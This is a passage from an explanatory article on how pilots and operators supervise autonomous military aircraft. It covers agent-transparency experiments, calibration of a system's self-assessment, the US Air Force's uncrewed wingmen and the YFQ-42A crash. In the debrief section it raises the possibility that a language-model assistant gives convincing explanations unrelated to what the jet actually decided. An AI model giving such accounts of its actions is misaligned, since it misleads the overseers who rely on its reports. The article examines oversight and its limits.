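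When participants had information about their current route only, those who saw the agent's reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, and participants had no way to check. Participants who saw the reason alone performed better than those who saw no reason and those who also saw the report's age, but they reported less trust in the agent than either group.

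In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on how readily they accepted bad advice. Individual differences mattered more. Among participants who saw reasons, those who had rated themselves less prone to complacency did better.

An operator needs to know the age of a report to answer Endsley's question about whether the system is getting good data. The trouble seems to have been that participants had to work out for themselves what an hour-old report implied. A display that showed how likely the fog was to have cleared might have helped them more, though nobody tested that version.

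*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the early experiments for Australia's defence research organisation. Showing operators the system's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. The findings on trust conflicted. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in an early version of the supply-robot study, showing reasons raised trust and showing uncertainty did not. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

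It is also unclear how far the principle extends to more independent software. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency could be a powerful remedy for hidden automation in the components of a complex system, but advised developers not to assume it would work as well for automation that behaves like an agent.

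### Agreement without better judgement

Critics of explanations worry mainly that reading them takes effort and that a plausible reason may persuade people to accept bad advice. The evidence on effort mostly favours explanations. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles in each. They had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover each vehicle, with advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time.

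For half of the missions, the display showed how the recommender ranked the importance of these factors. For the other half it also showed the recommender's calculations, the weather and other conditions it had considered, and their predicted effect on each plan. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload.

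The fuller display probably saved work because it did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done in their heads. Information that needs further interpretation can add work. Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that showing people a classifier's sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped them identify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

The worry about persuasion has more support. In two earlier experiments with a similar task, Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency made participants better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but also more inclined to agree with advice whether or not it was correct. Most of the benefit came from participants accepting correct advice more often. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made participants worse at rejecting incorrect advice and at distinguishing it from correct advice.

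Psychologists separate judgement from willingness to agree with a measure called sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, *F* is the share of incorrect advice they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who accepts all advice more readily raises both *H* and *F*, so *d*′ need not change. A display can raise *d*′ and still make a team perform worse, as an invented example shows.

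| | Simple display | Detailed display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 92% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| Right decisions when 75% of advice is correct | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| Right decisions when 25% of advice is correct | 65.0% | 60.5% |

If operators don't become warier as mistakes accumulate, as this example assumes, the detailed display is better when more than about 45% of the advice is correct. Below that, as can happen in very unfamiliar conditions, the simple display is better because it leaves the operator more sceptical. The 2024 experiment kept the recommender's accuracy at 75% throughout, so it could not reveal such a reversal.

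When 75% of advice is correct, operators with the detailed display accept 9 more good plans per 100 missions, but also 2.5 more bad ones. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a bad plan is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The ratio can easily exceed 3.6 when a bad plan can lose an aircraft and rejecting a good one wastes a few minutes.

### Estimating a chance of success

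An aircraft that could warn its operator when its advice was likely to be wrong might avoid this problem. Self-assessment is a system's estimate of whether it can do its task in the present conditions. In 2019 DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop learning systems that assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people they work with. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of British and American defence research, argues that military AI should show users both what it knows and what it does not know.

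An aircraft's software can estimate the chance that a task will succeed by simulating it many times. For a flight to photograph a bridge, each run would use slightly different winds, sensor errors and enemy positions. If the aircraft gets its photograph in 870 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 87%. Random variation between runs makes this figure uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, and 100,000 runs would reduce that to about 0.2. But if the simulation leaves out something important, such as a new enemy jammer, more runs won't correct the resulting error.

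A neural network that identifies objects usually produces its confidence differently. It gives each category *i* a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose a network has been trained only on images of tanks and trucks. An image that scores 4 for tank and 1 for truck gets a confidence of 95% for tank. A combine harvester, which was not in the training images, might score 6 for tank and 1 for truck because of its size and tracks. The confidence for tank would then be 99%. The formula divides 100% between tank and truck and leaves nothing for "neither".

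Engineers can detect some unfamiliar inputs by training several networks separately and treating disagreement between them as a warning, or by measuring how much a new image differs from the training images. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and an enemy can make a decoy look familiar.

### Checking the estimate

To check whether the software's estimates are calibrated, testers group missions with similar estimated chances of success and count how many in each group succeeded. About 90% of the missions rated at 90% should succeed. Measuring a success rate near 95% to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 missions, so testers need many missions in each group.

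Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. The aircraft in the earlier example, which finds and tracks vehicles, succeeded in 98% of tasks inside its operating envelope, 50% of tasks outside it, and 88.4% overall. If it reported an 88.4% chance of success before every task, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use them to decide when to take over.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalises this. For each task, testers subtract the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated probability and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The constant report of 88.4% scores 0.103. An aircraft that reported 98% inside its envelope and 50% outside would score 0.066, and would also give the operator the full knowledge of the boundary that was worth 7 points in that example.

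An average can also hide a failure in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the software rates 1,000 test missions at 90% each.

| Conditions | Missions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software passes the calibration test exactly, although its estimate is twice the true rate in unfamiliar conditions. If half of all missions in a war were unfamiliar, only 70% would succeed, while the display would still show 90%. Testers could find the problem by scoring unfamiliar conditions separately, but only for conditions they had thought of and could reproduce. This makes the software's self-assessment harder to check in unfamiliar conditions, when the operator needs it most.

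### How people use a stated confidence

The 2024 experiment also tested whether reporting the recommender's confidence helps. With each piece of advice, 67 of the 131 students received a rating of "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the other 64 received no rating. Overall, the ratings made no difference to accuracy, workload, trust or speed, whichever display the students used.

When advice came with lower confidence, the students rejected more incorrect advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a similar pattern in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots advice on in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow its advice blindly than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many reported that they always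 disagreed with low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Rejecting low-confidence advice can lead to worse decisions. If there are only two plans and low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, a person who always rejects it will be right only 40% of the time. Unless such advice is wrong more than half the time, the confidence report helps the operator only as a cue to check the plan more carefully. The fuller display gave the students the information to do this, but combining it with the confidence report brought no extra benefit. A broad label such as "somewhat confident" may also be too vague to guide much checking, although Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from numerical ratings either when people did a simple task of judging coloured dots.

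Researchers are still preparing to test more elaborate self-assessment. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues recruited 35 participants for a simulated maritime threat task to set a baseline for a decision aid that models experts' strategies and estimates its own reliability. This baseline can't show whether people will use those estimates well.

### Trust aboard an optionally piloted aircraft

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had more at stake than laboratory participants, who know that a bad decision will not hurt them. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat Challenger 2 light aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. The aircraft could fly with a safety pilot on board or under remote supervision. Two test pilots and three test engineers reviewed about 200 hours of data from 2021 to 2023, including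 cockpit video and flight records, and rated their own trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also rated how much trust they had needed at each moment to leave the software in control. In the model Wang and colleagues used, a person intervenes when this threshold exceeds their trust. The threshold was very low during taxiing. It rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, and fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It was highest during landing.

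Trust changed more slowly. It grew during the long cruise, as the software held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot, much as F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS through familiarity. Sudden movements could reduce it. If the nose dipped just after take-off, the pilots became stressed and trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. The pilots also preferred to fly the violent test manoeuvres themselves, although they knew the software had finer control.

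A pilot may take over from the software because of lower trust, higher stakes or impatience. During taxiing, for example, a pilot sometimes took over because the software drove too gently. Counting takeovers to measure trust, as researchers did in the L-29 experiments, can therefore be misleading.

The study can't establish much more than that. Five people rated their own feelings long after the flights, partly from video of their body language, and knew how each flight had ended. They had conducted the original tests, so they understood the aircraft far better than an ordinary crew would. Five of the seven authors worked for the company that developed the software. Ribbit had flown the tests to develop the aircraft, and nobody varied what the displays showed, so the results don't show whether transparency helped. The researchers also didn't compare trust with the software's actual chance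 of failure, so it is unclear whether the trust was calibrated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were made after the flights, and call for controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

### Finding failures before the crew does

Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone flies. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

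1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do.
2. Mark every point where information or control passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Work out what each failure would look like in the system under study.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

The list includes questions designers ask about the machine's behaviour, such as how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, how it reports uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly near the edge of the operating envelope. Designers also ask whether people will use the machine's output as intended.

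Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends an order for aircraft to land. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, busy controllers may not have time to understand it. Some might ignore it, and others might follow it without checking. Both reactions result from the frequent changes in advice, which designers could reduce by making the system wait for a larger change in the data before it revises its recommendation.

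The same remedy would suit an uncrewed jet whose stated chance of success hovered around the threshold at which its operator would take over. If the warning appeared below 45% and cleared only above 55%, it would not flicker with every gust of wind, but it would report real changes after a short delay.

The method is a way of organising questions, and Larwood and colleagues offer no experiment showing that teams who use it find more faults. It also faces the same obstacle as self-assessment. They suggest that a system could notify its operator when it reaches the edge of its envelope, but concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that confirming where it lies remains an open research problem.

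Better experiments would put trained crews under realistic pressure. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which were done in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues) describes a simulation called STAR-SKY that could bring experiments closer to those conditions. It lets researchers change how people and machines divide the work during a mission, according to factors such as the operator's workload, fatigue and trust. So far it has produced benchmark data from a small trial.

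Changing the division of work mid-mission could help an overloaded operator, but they also have to keep track of which tasks are currently theirs. A fighter pilot commanding uncrewed wingmen would have to do this, and read any report of the wingmen's limits, while flying an aircraft.

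## Uncrewed wingmen commanded from a fighter cockpit

The US Air Force ordered its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) into production while it was still working out how a fighter pilot would command them. On 17 June 2026 it awarded contracts to General Atomics and Anduril to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 and Anduril makes the FQ-44 (prototypes have a "Y" prefix). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) gives the longer-term goal as 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall. Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, will be the first to command CCAs from the air.

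### Who flies the aircraft

Two layers of software fly the uncrewed jet. The flight software, which the Air Force calls flight autonomy, keeps the jet stable and within its physical limits. The mission software, or mission autonomy, determines where the jet goes and which manoeuvres it flies. The fighter pilot gives the mission software a goal, such as patrolling an area, but does not steer the uncrewed jet. The mission software has more freedom to choose than the flight software, most of which is automation.

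In February 2026, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, explained to a panel how collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) keep safety-critical code separate from mission software (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). This separation lets engineers change the mission software quickly. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for CCAs, described the mission software as "essentially the pilot in the seat".

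The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard, makes the mission software replaceable by defining the interface between the software and the aircraft. One company's software can therefore fly another company's jet. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes flights with software from Collins on the YFQ-42 and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44. The Air Force wants to avoid depending on a single supplier.

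The U.S. Air Force plans to choose its main supplier of mission software by summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Crews who train before then may learn software that the Air Force does not choose.

### One order from the cockpit

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to patrol an area 40 km ahead and watch for enemy fighters. The pilot taps the order on a tablet, a data link carries it to the mission software, and the CCA reports back. Jensen outlined this sequence to the panel, but the details and the possible misunderstandings in the table are invented.

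| Step | What happens | How pilot and aircraft could misunderstand each other |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot gives the order | The tablet turns "patrol here" into a standard message | The pilot wants the jet to stay south of a missile battery, but the message does not include this |
| The data link sends it | The jet receives the message | The link drops out, and the pilot assumes the jet has the new order |
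| The mission software makes a plan | It chooses a route, height and speed | Its sensors show a threat that the pilot cannot see, or miss one that the pilot knows about |
| The flight software carries out the plan | It limits each command to what the aircraft can withstand | The jet turns more widely than the pilot expected |
| The jet reports back | The tablet shows "order accepted" | The pilot takes this to mean that the jet has understood the purpose of the order |

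The last step, the reply to the pilot, is the easiest to overlook. Jensen said it should tell the pilot whether the jet is doing what the pilot meant. An acknowledgement alone cannot do this, because it confirms only that a message arrived. If the tablet showed the planned route before the jet flew it, the pilot could see at once that the route passed too close to the missile battery.

The link is a particular problem for the F-22. Its communications equipment is older than the F-35's, and its pilots minimize radio emissions to stay hidden, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. A jet flying at 450 knots and reporting its position every 10 seconds would move 2.3 km between reports. Less frequent messages would make the fighter harder to detect but give the pilot older information about what the wingman was doing.

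Other crews also depend on the jet following the order. In Jensen's example, every pilot in a strike force of 150 aircraft has to trust that an autonomous jet will stay in its assigned block of airspace. Those pilots do not need to know its tactics. This trust is much easier to justify than trust in the jet's choice of target, because a safety monitor could keep the jet inside the block.

### What the tests have shown

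Since 2025 the tests have moved from substitute aircraft to the CCA prototypes.

| Date | Who gave the orders | Aircraft | What the public accounts describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | Two XQ-58As for each fighter | An air combat training scenario |
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Control by tablet during flight |
| February 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Patrols, changes of route and mock engagements |
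| April 2026 | Operational airmen on the ground | YFQ-44A | A series of flights from a simulated forward base |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

Hodges writes in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the flight with the XQ-58As, small uncrewed jets made by Kratos, reduced the pilots' workload. Hodges gives no measurements and does not say what the workload was compared with. Commanding two uncrewed jets might well be easier than flying the same mission without them but still harder than flying a fighter alone.

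The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. In a February test, the F-22 pilot could move its waypoints and order it to patrol or take on a threat, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) says the interface in this test replaced the earlier tablet. But Jensen, asked about the F-22 flights that same week, still described a pilot using a tablet, so the change may have been mainly to the software.

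In April, Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California without engineers or test pilots controlling it. Airmen used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight. Anduril said that a handful of maintainers with a few days' training could keep the jet flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. This is encouraging for ground crews, but the people giving orders were not also flying a fighter.

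In the October test, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype, and its software worked out how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The Air Force named the units involved but did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the mission software (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

None of these accounts covers how often a jet misread an order, how often someone had to intervene, or whether pilots could predict what the jet would do. Helfrich told the panel in February that the mission software had behaved in flight as it had in simulation, although engineers were still learning how to allow for wind. The tests support the claim that the aircraft can receive and act on orders, but they do not show how well a pilot would cope if it acted on one wrongly.

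Larger exercises could provide some of that evidence. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026, and that in September the Air Force planned to include them in Emerald Flag, an exercise with crewed aircraft. To measure how well pilots understand the CCAs, as well as whether the CCAs follow commands, observers could ask pilots to predict each response before the aircraft makes it.

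### Familiar controls, unfamiliar behaviour

On 24 February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched mission software mid-flight, from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says engineers can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months" and send new behaviour to the whole fleet at once. Jensen hopes eventually to fly, tell the supplier what went wrong and have a corrected version the next morning.

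Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, says the common standard keeps the cockpit controls the same when the mission software changes, so an F-22 pilot could use a new capability immediately. But he replied "We're not there yet" when the panel's moderator asked how the Air Force would train people to adapt to changed software.

Identical controls make orders easier to give, but they also make it harder for a pilot to notice that an aircraft's response has changed. A pilot may have learned that "patrol here" produces a wide oval at constant height. If another company's software carries out the same order as a series of climbs and turns, nothing on the tablet would warn the pilot. The updated jet that turned across a fighter's path in the earlier example posed the same danger, and the CCA programme would make such updates routine.

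The number of combinations of airframe and mission program also grows. Jensen said that the programs and airframes have different strengths. Two airframes with two programs give four combinations, and five programs would give ten, not counting updates. Experience with one combination may help with the others, but a pilot needs to know which habits carry over.

Human wingmen differ too, and fighter pilots routinely fly with people they have just met. They can do so because their air force trains and tests everyone on the same tactics. The Air Force could apply the same principle to software by requiring every program to respond in the same way to certain orders, especially "return home", "hold position" and "stop attacking". Suppliers could still compete on everything else. A common interface alone does not ensure consistent responses, because two programs can respond differently to identical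 messages.

Frequent updates would also require frequent practice, much of it in simulators. Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* describes a Navy simulator in which pilots can fly more sorties in a week than they could on open-air ranges in a year. That much practice might be enough for a monthly update. With a new version every morning, pilots would have to rely on a briefing about the changes, and the engineers who wrote the briefing might not know all of them.

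There could still be a strong case for updating the software overnight in wartime. If an enemy starts using a new radar mode that makes CCAs easy to shoot down, a fix could save more aircraft than crews' familiarity with the old software would. An update that makes patrols slightly more efficient could wait until crews had practised with it.

Crews also need a way to find out why a jet surprised them. In the debrief after a mission, fighter pilots question one another until they find the root of a mistake. Jensen said that having software engineers search through code would not work in a debrief, and that he wants a language model to explain what the jet did and why. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing an AI assistant called ARCADE for this purpose with his unit, according to the laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*.

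A language model could give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the jet's actual decision. Its explanations would be more reliable if engineers could check them against a record of the sensor data and the options the mission software had considered. Helfrich's team is trying to work out which commands and pieces of logic it can extract for that record.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. Flights of the type stopped for six weeks while the Air Force and the company reviewed the accident, though ground tests continued. The review found an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software,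 technical authorities endorsed the change, and on 21 May General Atomics announced that the YFQ-42A was flying again.

The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances. The YFQ-42A's autopilot uses a method called nonlinear inversion, according to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. This kind of autopilot starts with the motion it has to produce and works backwards through a model of the aircraft to find the right control movement. In simplified form, if the model predicts that a control movement *u* will produce an acceleration of *f* + *gu*, the autopilot obtains a desired acceleration *a* by commanding

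*u* = (*a* − *f*) / *g*.

A wrong weight or centre of gravity makes *f* and *g* wrong, so the autopilot's commands don't move the aircraft as intended. Sensor feedback can correct small errors, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover from a large one. The public accounts don't include the size of this error, or whether it began with a wrong figure or with the code that used it.

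David Alexander, the company's president, told Trimble that engineers had designed the autopilot for violent manoeuvres and that it had made only about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard, so its record is weak evidence of how a new autopilot would perform on a fighter-like jet.

Even 43 faultless flights would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7% per flight, with 95% confidence. If the 43 flights include the crash, that limit rises to about 11%. These figures apply to the old software, and the correction has presumably lowered the risk.

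An operator's knowledge was unlikely to save the aircraft once it was airborne. The operator had only moments to act, and an order to climb or level off would probably have passed through the same faulty autopilot. Before take-off, a crew might have caught a wrong figure if the display had shown the autopilot's weight and balance values next to the loading records. If the figures were correct but the code misused them, that comparison would not have revealed the fault. Like the airspeed sensor failure on Watchkeeper, this looks like a fault that engineers had to prevent.

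The mission software did not cause the crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) stresses that the autopilot is separate from the mission software, which Shield AI and Collins are developing. The programme relies on this separation to make rapid changes safe, but the separation protects the aircraft from a bad mission program only if the flight software works. New mission software may also require harder manoeuvres than the flight software has performed before, which can expose faults in the flight software.

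Weight and balance also change during a mission as a jet burns fuel and releases weapons. The YFQ-42A has since fired its first missile from its weapons bay, so its autopilot has to calculate both correctly in flight as well as at take-off.

Helfrich described the accident as "failing forward", and the Air Force argued that it was right to accept risk in testing so that crews would face less of it in operations. This argument is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but weaker when the aircraft fly close to people. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* also quotes Helfrich as saying in April that an "85% solution" now was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. The usefulness of such a solution to a pilot would depend largely on whether the pilot knows what is missing.

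### How many wingmen one pilot can manage

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he described the mental load on operators as already overwhelming. He was speaking about operators in general before he turned to CCAs, so the remark is not a finding from the CCA tests.

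The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one pilot to command. Its plan pairs two with each fighter, according to Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026), which adds that pilots may be able to command more. Trevithick cites earlier suggestions of three to eight. To command a fleet of 500 CCAs all at once, the Air Force would need 250 fighters at two CCAs each but only 63 at eight, so commanders will have a strong reason to assign more to each pilot.

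A pilot's workload can rise faster than the number of wingmen. Suppose that each wingman needs the pilot's full attention in 5% of the minutes in a mission, independently of the others. With two wingmen, both would need it in the same minute about once every 400 minutes. With eight, at least two would need it in the same minute about once every 18 minutes.

The real figure would probably be worse, because wingmen flying together tend to meet the same problems at the same time. One jammer could cut all their links. If they all run the same software, a flaw in a new version could make all eight do the wrong thing at once, while the pilot is also busy with whatever triggered the flaw.

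Jensen told the panel that the mental burden of managing CCAs was "quite high" so far, but he expected it to fall as the software improved. Helfrich described how this might happen. Pilots helping to develop the interface at first wanted to see all the information and control every detail. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and began to give broad orders, like plays in American football.

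This could reflect calibrated trust or the start of over-trust. Hundreds of good results are a sound reason to stop checking a routine task in similar conditions, but they are weak evidence about conditions that the simulator left out. A pilot who has stopped looking at details will also be slower to notice when they matter, a problem Endsley called the automation conundrum.

### A simple interface over a complex aircraft

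Cropsey's remedy is to make the battle simple for the person fighting it. He compared a CCA to a phone, which contains very complex electronics but responds to a touch. Jensen used the same comparison when asked whether pilots would need a manual and training syllabus for the tablet. Nobody has a manual for a smartphone, he said, and the tablet should be as easy to use.

The analogy holds in one respect, because pilots do not need to know most of what happens inside a machine, as the F-35 shows. Some experiments on transparency also support leaving information out, since extra detail about an agent's reasoning sometimes made people's decisions worse.

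But a phone, like the household thermostat, can be easy to use without revealing its limits. An out-of-date map usually delays a phone's owner by a few minutes, while a pilot who misjudges a wingman's limits could lose an aircraft. Watchkeeper's Master Override was also simple to use, but that did not make its effect on the landing software clear.

A phone's owner also learns by trial and error, because most mistakes are harmless and the result is visible at once. The pilot of an F-22 may never see how a wingman 40 km away responded to an order. Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes in simulators first, which would let them learn some of this by trial and error. They would need to practise handling failures as well as flying successful missions, so they would still need the training syllabus that Jensen joked about, even if they didn't need lessons in using the tablet.

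A simple display could help pilots understand the jet's limits if designers chose its contents for that purpose. It would have to show whether the jet can carry out the current order in current conditions and, if not, why. It should also flag any order to which the jet now responds differently from when the pilot last flew with it. These messages need little space but are hard to produce, because the software has to detect its own limits and engineers have to know what an update has changed.

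A General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear. BAE Systems has shown a prototype helmet that projects selected information onto a visor with twice the display area of current models, so that pilots can keep looking outside. BAE has not said when it will enter service. Such a helmet can put a warning where the pilot will see it, but someone still has to decide which warnings to show.

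### Pilots as early users

Heather Penney, who directs research at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, argues that designers must plan for the human part of the team from the beginning. At the February panel, she welcomed the decision to involve combat pilots while the aircraft were still prototypes. A 2022 report had already called on the Air Force to build trust before adding uncrewed wingmen (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*).

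The Air Force normally develops an aircraft, tests it and then gives it to operational crews. With CCAs, Jensen's unit works beside the manufacturers' testers and talks to the software companies almost daily. Pilots can object to a confusing display while it is still easy to change. Epperson added that under the usual sequence, the Air Force would have to build trust after the aircraft entered service.

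One drawback of involving users early is that they stop being typical. Jensen's unit works with instructors from the Air Force's weapons school, who are among the service's best tacticians and have watched the software develop from its first versions. They may find an interface obvious because they remember why each feature is there. Before fielding a display, the Air Force should also test it on ordinary squadron pilots who have never seen it, using a version of the mission software they haven't practised with.

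The other services have more basic worries. In spring 2025, Col. Derek Brannon of the US Marine Corps said that his service still had a lot to learn about flying an uncrewed jet next to an F-35 and "not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025) notes that existing collision-avoidance systems are mostly meant for controlled airspace, where aircraft move more predictably than in combat. The Marines have since chosen a version of the XQ-58 with landing gear. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they expect to spend the next couple of years showing that it is safe and effective to fly.

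Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, says naval pilots need to trust uncrewed wingmen as much as human ones, and UAS Vision's *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen* emphasises flying with them. Flying together is a good way to learn, but human wingmen may be the wrong standard for trust. An uncrewed wingman could deserve more trust than a person to hold an exact position for hours, and much less to recognise that a situation has changed.

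The three services also want to pass control of these aircraft to one another during a mission. Jensen expects dozens of people may direct a single CCA in a day. A Navy pilot could then use familiar controls to take over an Air Force jet whose mission software changed that morning, without ever having flown with that version.
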